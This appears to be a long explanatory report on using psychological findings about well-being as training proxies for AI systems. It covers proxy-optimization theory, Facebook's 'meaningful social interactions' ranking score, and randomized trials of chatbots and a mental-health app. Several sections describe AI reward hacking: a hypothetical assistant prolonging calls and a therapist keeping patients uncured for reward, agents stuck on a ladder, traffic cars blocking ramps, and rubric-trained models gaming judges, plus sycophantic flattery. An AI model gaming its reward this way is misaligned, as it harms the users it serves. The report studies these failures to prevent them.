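A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to large errors in the inferred values. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would be indifferent to an offer of 900 points of enjoyment now in exchange for a loss of 1,000 points next month, because the loss feels like 900 today. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 calculates that the loss feels like 910, so it may infer that the enjoyment is worth 910, which is 10 points too high. If the person's everyday choices involve differences of one point, this error is ten times as large as those differences. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the discount factor, however small, there are values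 a person could have that the learner will get badly wrong. The same is true of errors about what the person thinks their actions will lead to.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between the true and inferred values. Skalse and Abate object that two sets of values can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders, so they use a measure that depends on the ranking and ignores the overall size of the stakes. If someone slightly prefers tea to coffee and the learner infers the reverse, the error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure but large by Skalse and Abate's.

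For a single cup, the smaller figure seems right. That figure is less reassuring if an AI system acts on the reversed ranking in millions of decisions or pursues it to an extreme. The pessimistic proofs, however, allow almost any values, including strange ones that few people hold. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some of these out could improve the guarantees, as long as the learner still considers the person's true values possible.

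### The case against copying observed behaviour

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should rely less on observed choices. It distinguishes empirical alignment, which fits an AI system to what people do (as in RLHF and DPO), from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to principles chosen in advance (such as a written constitution). The paper mainly criticizes empirical alignment before deployment, because it builds any bias in the observations into the model, where the bias is hard to find and remove.

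Many of these biases don't shrink as the data grow. If only delighted and furious users click the rating buttons, collecting more clicks will measure their opinions more precisely but still leave out everyone else's. More data also won't fix the bias when raters differ from the people who will use the system, or when nobody recorded a factor that influenced the raters' choices. The people giving feedback can also change as they use a system. After a year with a chatbot, someone may come to judge replies by what that chatbot usually writes.

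Rodemann and colleagues add that people often break rules they accept. Most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but experiments show that many choose inconsistently, especially when there are many options. One remedy is for the system to ask only about the first two pairs and infer the third preference from the answers. The resulting preferences are consistent but may be wrong, because the system skips a question that might have exposed a mistake in an earlier answer.

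They support their case by comparing two methods of generating text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. The first method scored higher, 87 to 83, on a measure of how closely the output resembled human writing. The second scored higher, 90 to 82, on a measure based on chosen principles, coherence and variety. Human judges also preferred the second method, and 66% of them found its text more coherent.

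This shows that imitating human writing is a poor way to please human readers. It doesn't show that developers can do without observing people, because the evidence for the principles came from human judges. Choosing principles still requires psychology, because the argument for them assumes a psychological finding, that people are better at stating sensible rules than at following them.

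## What optimization does to an error in a borrowed finding

A small error in a finding can do a lot of damage when the finding is part of an objective. Training selects for the replies that score highest, and some replies score highly only because the finding is wrong. The damage can begin before training, when the designer chooses which finding to use.

### Choosing the luckiest finding

Suppose a designer reads 20 studies, each of a different behavioural marker, and rewards the one with the largest effect. Each study compared two groups of 50 people, so its estimate of $d$ has a standard error of about 0.2, which is the typical size of the chance error. If none of the markers works, the 20 estimates scatter around zero. The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best marker will look like this:

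$$d \approx 1.87 \times 0.2 \approx 0.37$$

This equals the effect of gratitude exercises on positive feelings in the megastudy of 10,696 people, so the designer can't tell the two apart by effect size. Preregistration doesn't help either, because all 20 studies may be honest and published in full, and the bias comes from the designer choosing the marker with the largest effect. With 100 useless markers, the best would appear to have an effect of 0.50. With 20 markers and 1,600 participants in each study, the best would appear to have an effect of only 0.09.

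Selection is less harmful when some of the markers work. Suppose the true effects average 0.10 and have a standard deviation of 0.10. Of 20 markers, the one with the largest estimated effect will have an estimate of about 0.52 and a true effect of about 0.18. That is still better than the average of 0.10 the designer would get by picking a marker at random, but a weight based on the published effect would be nearly three times too large.

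Training selects replies in much the same way. An automatic scorer makes errors, and the replies with the highest scores tend to be the ones where the errors were favourable. If half of the variation in scores is error, and both the errors and the replies' true quality follow a bell curve, about half of the winning reply's lead over the average reply is real. The user still gains, but by less than the score suggests. The shortfall is larger only if scores stop matching the user's interests among the highest-scoring replies.

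### What a weak correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much protection a correlation gives against such a loss. They start from a system whose proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward, and prove that after any further training:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured across the starting system's behaviour. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the system has moved from that behaviour. For a chatbot, it is the average ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, taken over the replies the chatbot now gives, minus 1. If half of a chatbot's replies ask a question, and training makes it give only those replies, in the same proportions as before, each becomes twice as likely, so $\chi^2 = 1$. A proxy that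 measures whether a reply asks a question then rises by exactly one standard deviation. With $r = 0.25$, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13 standard deviations.

That example is unusually favourable because the chatbot achieved the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of this maximum. That threshold is 96.8% at $r = 0.25$, the median in the original SCORE studies, and 99.5% at $r = 0.10$, the median in the replications.

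Few methods of optimization are that efficient. A simple method is to generate several replies and send the user the one with the highest score. The table shows the results at $r = 0.25$ if the scores follow a bell curve.

| Replies to choose from | Proxy gain | True gain if well-being rises in a straight line with the score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
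| 20 | 1.87 | 0.47 | −4.3 |

A negative guarantee means only that the correlation alone can't rule out a loss. With 20 replies to choose from, the user might gain about half a standard deviation or lose several, depending on what the rare, very high-scoring replies are like. A study of ordinary behaviour reveals little about those replies. With a much stronger correlation of $r = 0.8$, even a choice among 20 replies has a small positive guarantee.

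Laidlaw and colleagues also tested proxies in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when the cars drive much as people do. After training on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers behind them waited. The true reward became about 25 times worse than at the start. In all five settings, the proxy was correlated with the true reward at first, and unrestrained training left the true reward lower than at the start.

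A designer can't simply take $r$ from a psychology paper and put it into this formula. Psychologists usually report correlations across people, whereas the $r$ in the formula is a correlation across the system's own behaviour. The two can even have opposite signs. People who exercise a lot tend to have slower resting heart rates than people who don't, but anyone's heart beats faster during exercise. Likewise, people who have many deep conversations may be more satisfied with their lives, while a more probing reply could leave the user who receives it less satisfied. To find the right $r$, a designer would have to score a sample of the chatbot's replies and measure how much each one helped.

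### Rewarding a cause of well-being

Even a marker that causes well-being can be a bad thing to reward. Social contact may be such a marker, since the experiments on talking to friends and strangers suggest that it improves mood. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a model with three situations to show what can go wrong when a system is rewarded for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal.

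Here is their model with an invented story. A user loves seeing an old friend but hates the phone calls it takes to arrange a visit. An ordinary week is worth 0 to her, a week of calls is worth −1, and a week with the friend is worth 20. The friend travels a lot, so on average 15 ordinary weeks pass before she can start arranging the next visit. If an AI assistant helps her to make the calls and then the visit, her average week is worth:

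$$\frac{15 \times 0 - 1 + 20}{17} \approx 1.12$$

Now suppose the developer knows that social contact is good for people and changes the reward so that a week of calls earns the assistant 2 points. The assistant then earns 2 points a week if it keeps her on the phone and never settles on a date, but an average of only $(2 + 20)/17 \approx 1.29$ if it arranges the visits. It therefore learns to prolong the calls, and her average week is worth −1, the worst result possible in the model. This happens whenever a week of calls earns more than 1.25 points, even though the visit still earns 20.

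According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is severe when the best outcomes can't happen often and the steps towards them are unpleasant but can be repeated indefinitely. Most social contact is pleasant, so a chatbot that encouraged too much of it would usually do less harm. Therapy fits the conditions better. In treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients practise resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for longer and longer periods. An AI therapist rewarded for each success could keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would stop coming and earn it nothing more. This case is hypothetical, but something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

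The reward in that game came from human feedback, so nobody had decided to reward the ladder. People often choose an option because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that takes this as a matter of taste will cook more vegetables, when it could have looked for healthier ice cream. They prove that a standard method of learning rewards can make this mistake even with unlimited data.

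Anderson and colleagues suggest a value model that largely avoids the problem. Another week of calls that brings the visit no closer doesn't change the predicted outcome, so it earns no reward.

### When the marker rises and well-being falls

Medical researchers know this danger well, because they often test drugs on a surrogate, a measurement used in place of an outcome that would take too long to observe. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the trial that tested whether two of these drugs also saved lives. Researchers gave 755 patients one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high among patients taking the drugs.

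*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), this can happen even if the surrogate and outcome are strongly correlated, or if raising the surrogate is proven to improve the outcome on average.

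Tyler VanderWeele, whose list of the parts of a good life appears in several of the AI proposals, suggested three questions for judging the risk. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes them, and they apply equally well to a chatbot rewarded for deep conversation:

- Could the chatbot do harm in some other way? Suppose each deep conversation adds 0.2 points to a user's well-being, and the chatbot adds three a week. If the time comes out of phone calls worth a full point, the user gains 0.6 and loses 1.
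- Could something else explain the correlation, such as happiness itself making people talk more deeply?
- Could the chatbot change the behaviour of different people from those who benefit?

The last possibility is the easiest to miss, because it can cause harm even if the original study was a perfect experiment. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Deep conversation makes the 60 open users 2 points happier and the 40 private users 1 point less happy. The average gain is 0.8 points, and an experiment that randomly assigned people to have deep conversations would correctly report this.

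| Users | Effect of deep conversation on each | Having it before the chatbot | Having it afterwards | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 open users | +2 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 private users | −1 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| All 100 | +0.8 on average | 60 | 90 | −30 |

The open users already have deep conversations, so the chatbot can only increase this marker by getting people who dislike deep conversations to have them. The share of users having deep conversations rises from 60% to 90%, which a developer tracking only that marker would consider a success, but average well-being falls by 0.3 points.

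*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In this example, the first is that people with more of the marker must do better, both with and without the chatbot. The second is that the chatbot must shift the marker upwards across the whole range. The third is that, among people with the same level of the marker, those using the chatbot must do at least as well as those who aren't. The example breaks the third condition because the users having deep conversations after the chatbot arrives include 30 who would rather not have them. A developer can't learn this from the published study and has to measure well-being among the chatbot's own users.

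### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers study these failures in language models by training on an easy-to-obtain score and tracking a more trustworthy one that is not used in training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the best-known result, from Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023. As training moved a model away from its starting behaviour, the trustworthy score rose quickly, then more slowly, and eventually fell.

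The closest recent parallel to scoring behavioural markers is training on rubrics, in which an AI judge checks each reply against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger model grade its answers to a separate set of questions. At first both scores rose. After about 240 training steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge may be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge would not make one score fall while the other rises.

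A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a strong judge, then asked three leading AI models to compare its medical answers with the original model's. These three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

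Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Facts and disclaimers that belong in an answer are easy to list, but listing every way an answer can be misleading or tedious is hard. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. If it is right, the markers that Anderson and colleagues suggest, such as inviting the user to take another perspective, may have the same problem, because a chatbot can add an invitation to every reply whether or not it helps. ImpactBench is better balanced, since 43% of its metrics are for avoiding harmful behaviour.

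The judges' mistakes also matter for well-being. Of the medical criteria that a weak judge newly credited the model with satisfying, all three reference models rejected 39%, and this share rose to 65% by the end of training. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that did only one of two required things. A scorer could make the same mistake with one of Anderson and colleagues' markers, which is that a chatbot should sympathize with users without necessarily agreeing with them. If the scorer checked only for sympathy, it would reward flattery.

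Testing the scorer on old conversations may not reveal such problems. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. A larger AI judge, trained on readers' votes, rated the results on a scale like chess ratings. One writing model's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 with further training. The most accurate judges often did not produce the best writing models. In one comparison, an early version of a judge, with 79% accuracy on a fixed set of stories, trained a better writing model than a later version with 82%.

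These ratings have their own weaknesses. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare the output of their two main training methods, it found no clear difference. In one successful run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. None of these experiments measured what happened to users, so they show only how a score can diverge from a better score. The gap between a score and someone's well-being could be larger or smaller.

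### When mild optimization is harmless

Optimizing a weak proxy a little does no harm on average if higher-scoring replies are at least slightly better for users and the system keeps choosing among replies it already gives fairly often. Both scores rose together early in Yang and colleagues' training, which is consistent with this. Stopping training at step 240 would have kept the improvement.

However, no fixed number of training steps is safe. In one set of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest writers performed best at around step 460, near the end of training, while the largest peaked at about step 130. More optimization is not always worse, either. In another set, loosening the restraint that kept a writer close to its starting behaviour improved its ratings from the larger judge.

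The amount of useful optimization also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad and colleagues show that in a simplified model the largest possible true gain grows with $\sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is another measure of how far the system has moved from its starting behaviour. Once $K$ is well above $\ln M$, moving farther can't add much and may do harm. In their experiments, which used an AI model in place of human raters, the effect of $M$ closely matched the prediction for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

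Mild optimization doesn't fix the problem when the true effect is the opposite of the published one, and it achieves very little when the effect is real but weak. At $r = 0.10$, sending the higher-scoring of two replies improves well-being by about 0.06 standard deviations, assuming well-being rises linearly with the score. If the chosen reply is also slightly less accurate or slightly more annoying, the user may be better off without the marker.

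## What happened when AI systems were built or tested on claims about well-being

In January 2018 Facebook, acting on a published claim about social media, changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. It said the change was for its users' well-being. Journalists later obtained internal documents that describe what followed. Researchers have since measured well-being directly in randomized trials of ranking algorithms and chatbots. In two large trials the systems changed people's attitudes or behaviour but did not lastingly improve their well-being, while a mental health app in Mexico had benefits that lasted for months.

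### Why Facebook changed its ranking

The claim was that exchanging messages and comments with friends on social media (active use) is good for people and that scrolling through posts without responding (passive use) is bad for them. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), both researchers at Facebook, set out the evidence in *Hard Questions* a month before the change.

Facebook's main evidence that passive use is harmful was an experiment at the University of Michigan. Students who had to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who had to post or talk to friends on it. Its evidence that active use is beneficial was a study it had conducted with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. People who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness. The improvements were greater when they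 communicated with close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough to produce them. The essay *Facebook needs a Surgeon General’s warning* objects that the company's argument depended on this one study, published in 2016.

Some other evidence did not fit the distinction. In one study, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though liking a post is a way of responding to it. In an experiment at Cornell, stressed students felt better about themselves after five minutes of scrolling through their own profiles, which involves no interaction with anyone.

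Facebook also had a business reason to want more interaction. *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that the company was facing criticism that social media can make people feel depressed and isolated. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found a less publicized motive in the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, but they call for different measures, because a company would track well-being by asking people how they are doing and interaction by counting things like comments.

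### How the score worked

Facebook counted comments and other interactions. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for advice, and show them higher in the News Feed. The company created a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, to decide how much each interaction was worth.

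According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a team put together the first version of the score in just over a month. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also predicted how many new posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write, using experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. The score therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which may have little to do with what is good for them.

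| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| A like | 1 |
| A reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| A reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| A "significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least five different words | 30 |

The company could then multiply the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A stranger's comment "You are a complete idiot" has five different words, so it earns 9 points, compared with 1 for a friend's like. A holiday photo that gets 20 likes and two proper comments from friends earns 80 points, while an article that provokes ten such insults between strangers earns 90.

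The weights also didn't match what the survey respondents had said. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw this as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Yet a reshare with a few added words got as much weight as a thoughtful reply. Respondents also cared more about whom they interacted with than about how, and the multipliers reflected this only roughly. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a presentation from May 2018 in which an employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to adding a "friend" one didn't care about, because that person's posts would rarely appear. Colleagues disagreed, but if the employee was right, Facebook friends were a poor proxy for the close friends in the 2016 study.

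### What the internal documents reported

The score helped the business by slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. It also had some benefits for users, who found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

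Publishers and political parties had adapted to the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now spread best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. An internal analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

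These complaints are weak evidence on their own. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Facebook's own tests are more persuasive. Part of the algorithm favoured posts that people were likely to comment on or share as they passed along a chain of reshares. When the company reduced this effect for political and health information, less false content spread.

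Facebook adopted that fix for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the score the fix was meant to repair.

Facebook had been more willing to adjust its use of the meaningful social interactions (MSI) score when the score reduced usage. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. Zuckerberg had given video as the main example of the passive consumption that was worse for people's well-being.

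### Later evidence on active and passive use

A 2022 review by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues, *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, covered 40 surveys. Researchers had defined active and passive use in 36 different ways and reported 172 associations with well-being or its opposite, such as symptoms of depression. Most of the studies did not support the claim that active use improves well-being and passive use harms it.

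Godard and Holtzman (2023) pooled 141 studies with about 145,000 people in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*. Most of the 897 correlations were weaker than 0.10. Active users reported somewhat higher well-being ($r = 0.15$) but also slightly more anxiety ($r = 0.12$). The clearest result was that they felt more supported online ($r = 0.34$), which is unsurprising, since people who write to others tend to get replies. Passive use was correlated with worse emotional outcomes in general, but not within social media groups.

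A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in well-being between people, and part of it may arise because happier people write to their friends more. Certain kinds of contact may still help certain people, but the correlation was far too weak to justify expecting that a feed with more comments would make its users noticeably happier.

An experiment from late 2018 gives some idea of how people fared under the new ranking. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. Deactivating raised their subjective well-being, and they spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. The ranking change had evidently not made Facebook good for the average participant. There was no matching experiment with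 the old ranking, so it is unknown whether the change made Facebook worse for people.

### Was the finding or the score to blame?

Even if the claim about active use had been true, the score would still have rewarded insults between strangers, which the 2016 study gave no reason to encourage. If the claim was false, but Facebook had counted only private exchanges between people who had named each other as close friends, users would probably have gained little from seeing more of their friends' posts. But publishers would have had much less to gain from starting arguments.

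The weak finding mainly explains why a large gain in well-being was unlikely, and the score explains most of the reported anger. The two errors are connected because "active use" is such a broad label that a count of comments could seem to measure it. The original evidence was narrower, and the score left out the conditions that had made the finding plausible, such as closeness and one-to-one contact. To find this problem, someone would have had to read the comments that raised the score or ask users whether those exchanges had helped them, because replicating the 2016 study would not have exposed it.

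### Other ways to rank posts

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They asked 9,386 people to install a browser extension that changed what they saw for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. A control group had the extension but saw the platforms' usual ranking. Two of the alternative rankings moved posts up if software rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, or extra news from reliable sources.

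On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. The rankings had no effect on well-being. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly in the groups that saw extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X.

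The result for hostility could be due to chance, because it was significant only at the 0.05 level and the researchers had preregistered ten outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one result significant at that level. But two earlier experiments found similar reductions, of 2.1 points and about 1 point, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

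The experiment detected no effect on well-being. If it measured well-being as precisely as hostility, it would have detected a change of 0.04 standard deviations about five times in six. But none of the algorithms had well-being as its main aim, and the extension didn't work on phones, where most social media use takes place.

The experiment also changed only what the participants saw, so publishers had no reason to write different posts. Much of the trouble at Facebook came from publishers and political parties responding to the score. An experiment on individual users would miss such responses, which may help explain why earlier studies with Facebook's owner, Meta, found no effect on polarization when they removed most reshares from people's feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment, because creators would have a reason to post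 more constructive material. Facebook's experience gives this prediction some support, but also suggests that creators would learn to imitate whatever the software rates as compassionate.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

The largest of the chatbot trials comes from a team led by the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. They were randomly assigned to one of eight versions of the chatbot, which combined three choices:

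- a basic prompt about safety, or a fuller one based on methods from psychological therapy
- general advice, or specific steps to take
- no information about the participant, or access to their personal details and questionnaire answers

In the ninth condition, the control, people talked to the chatbot about their hobbies and interests. Everyone answered well-being questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants completed the last round.

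Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very serious still reported following the advice. Giving the chatbot personal information increased the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two choices made no clear difference.

The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Rates of worsening depression and anxiety were similar in all groups.

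People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, by 0.11 points at the follow-up. In the hobby control group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also did better than those who did not, by 0.17 points. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those already ready to make changes may be more likely to both follow advice and feel better. Without the control group, a developer could easily have taken the first result as a reason to reward a chatbot for giving advice that people act on.

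The trial can't show which explanation is right. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points. Even if following advice caused a gain of 0.11, average well-being would rise by only $0.16 \times 0.11 \approx 0.02$ points, which is well within the margin of error. A developer who used the rate of advice-following as a proxy for well-being would still have recorded a large success, even though users gained very little or nothing.

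### A mental health app in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) found a much larger benefit. The study recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Half got free access to an app called Mindsurf, and the other half got access six months later. The app is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that improve their mood. It has a chatbot, a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments.

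Over those six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen woman with the app would have better mental health than a randomly chosen woman without it about 58% of the time. The app also improved sleep and reduced missed work, and severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. Experts who forecast the results had expected smaller effects.

The benefit lasted even though most of the women stopped using the app. In the first week 82% used it, but by six months fewer than 10% did, and average total use was about four hours. Angelucci and colleagues randomly gave some of the women six months of access instead of three. The longer access increased use by 39% but had no further effect on mental health. The most likely explanation is that the women learned techniques early on, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines, and kept using them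 without the app.

A company that judges a chatbot by how often people return would have concluded that Mindsurf was failing while its users were still benefiting from it.

### How the control group changes the answer

The British and Mexican trials made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Mexico, Angelucci and colleagues compared an app with no app, so their result includes every effect of having access. Women given access may have benefited from the exercises, from having something to talk to, or from expecting to feel better. They were also 35% more likely than the control group to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, though this doesn't explain most of the gain. In the UK, everyone talked to the same AI model, so the comparison excluded any benefit shared by both kinds of conversation.

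An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an app improves well-being by 0.30 standard deviations, of which 0.10 comes from the hope of getting help, 0.10 from friendly conversation and 0.10 from the exercises. Suppose also that knowing they are on a waiting list makes people feel 0.05 standard deviations worse.

| Control group | Estimated effect of the app |
|---|---|
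| A waiting list | 0.35 |
| People who don't know they are missing anything | 0.30 |
| A leaflet that raises the same hopes but does nothing else | 0.20 |
| A chatbot that raises the same hopes and talks about hobbies | 0.10 |

All four estimates are correct, but they answer different questions. A health service that can offer distressed women only the app or nothing needs an estimate close to the second. A developer deciding whether to reward the chatbot for guiding people through exercises needs the last, because the rest of the benefit would occur without that reward. A trial of the well-being app Flourish compared 486 students who either had access to the app or were on a waiting list, so it can't show which part of the app a developer should copy.

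The hobby conversations were also a demanding comparison, because the chatbot gave practical suggestions in those too, and 59.5% of the people in that group said they had followed them. Well-being returned roughly to its starting level in all the groups, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely. But every group talked to a chatbot, so we can't be sure whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

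Comparing two chatbots only with each other can also mislead. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 points higher than those whose chatbot did not, but the personalized advice made no difference compared with the hobby group. A company that reported only the first result could advertise that personalization improves well-being. Luettgau and colleagues think it more likely that personalization offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem.

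The trials differed in more than their control groups. The Mexican women were in distress, so they had more room to improve than the average British adult. They also used Mindsurf, which was designed as therapy, for about four hours in total, compared with 20 minutes of chatbot use in the British trial. Testing Mindsurf against a chatbot that talks about hobbies, with similar women, would show how much of the benefit depends on the therapy.

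Other trials have looked for harm. The best known is probably a 2026 study of sycophantic AI published in *Science*. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues from the same year as evidence that talking with chatbots can make people less inclined to act for the good of others and more emotionally dependent. These effects could easily go unnoticed in a trial that measured only mood, since people may enjoy being told they are right. In the British trial, an exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. If this holds up, a high rate of advice-following could be partly due to flattery.

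### Why these trials are hard to repeat

Researchers who want to repeat a chatbot study may find that the chatbot has changed or is no longer available, whereas psychologists repeating an old experiment can usually hand out the same questionnaire or instructions. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, list frequent updates among the reasons research on people and AI is difficult to replicate.

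Luettgau and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-4o used in the British trial, which dates from May 2024, and this helps anyone who wants to repeat their work. The name "GPT-4o" alone would not have been enough, because a team that repeated the trial through ChatGPT in April 2025 might have got the version that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. If that team had found a different effect on well-being, nobody could have said whether the original result was wrong or the chatbot had changed.

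Variation in effects between versions can be treated like variation between countries. Suppose the true effect of chatbot advice averages 0.10 standard deviations across versions, with a $\tau$ of 0.10. The results of two perfectly accurate trials of different versions would typically differ by about 0.14, which is more than the average effect. About one version in six would make people worse off. A trial of one version with a million participants would measure that version's effect very precisely but reveal little about the next version's.

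A single version of a chatbot can also answer the same message differently each time. These differences mostly average out in a large trial, but in a small one a few unusually good or bad conversations can affect the result. Users add further variation, since a person who asks for reassurance will get a different treatment than one who asks for a plan. To repeat a study properly, researchers therefore need the instructions given to the chatbot, its settings and examples of its output, but Pi and colleagues note that published reports often leave such details out.

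The British trial tested a model together with a filter that checked each reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. That is too few to change the average much, but the trial can't show how safe the model would be without the filter.

Most trials are also short. Mitchell and colleagues describe several that lasted three or four weeks and one that lasted twelve, whereas some people use chatbots for years. Participants often have to talk to the chatbot on a schedule, and they know researchers are recording them, so they may confide less than they otherwise would. People who drop out or refuse to be recorded may also differ from those who stay.

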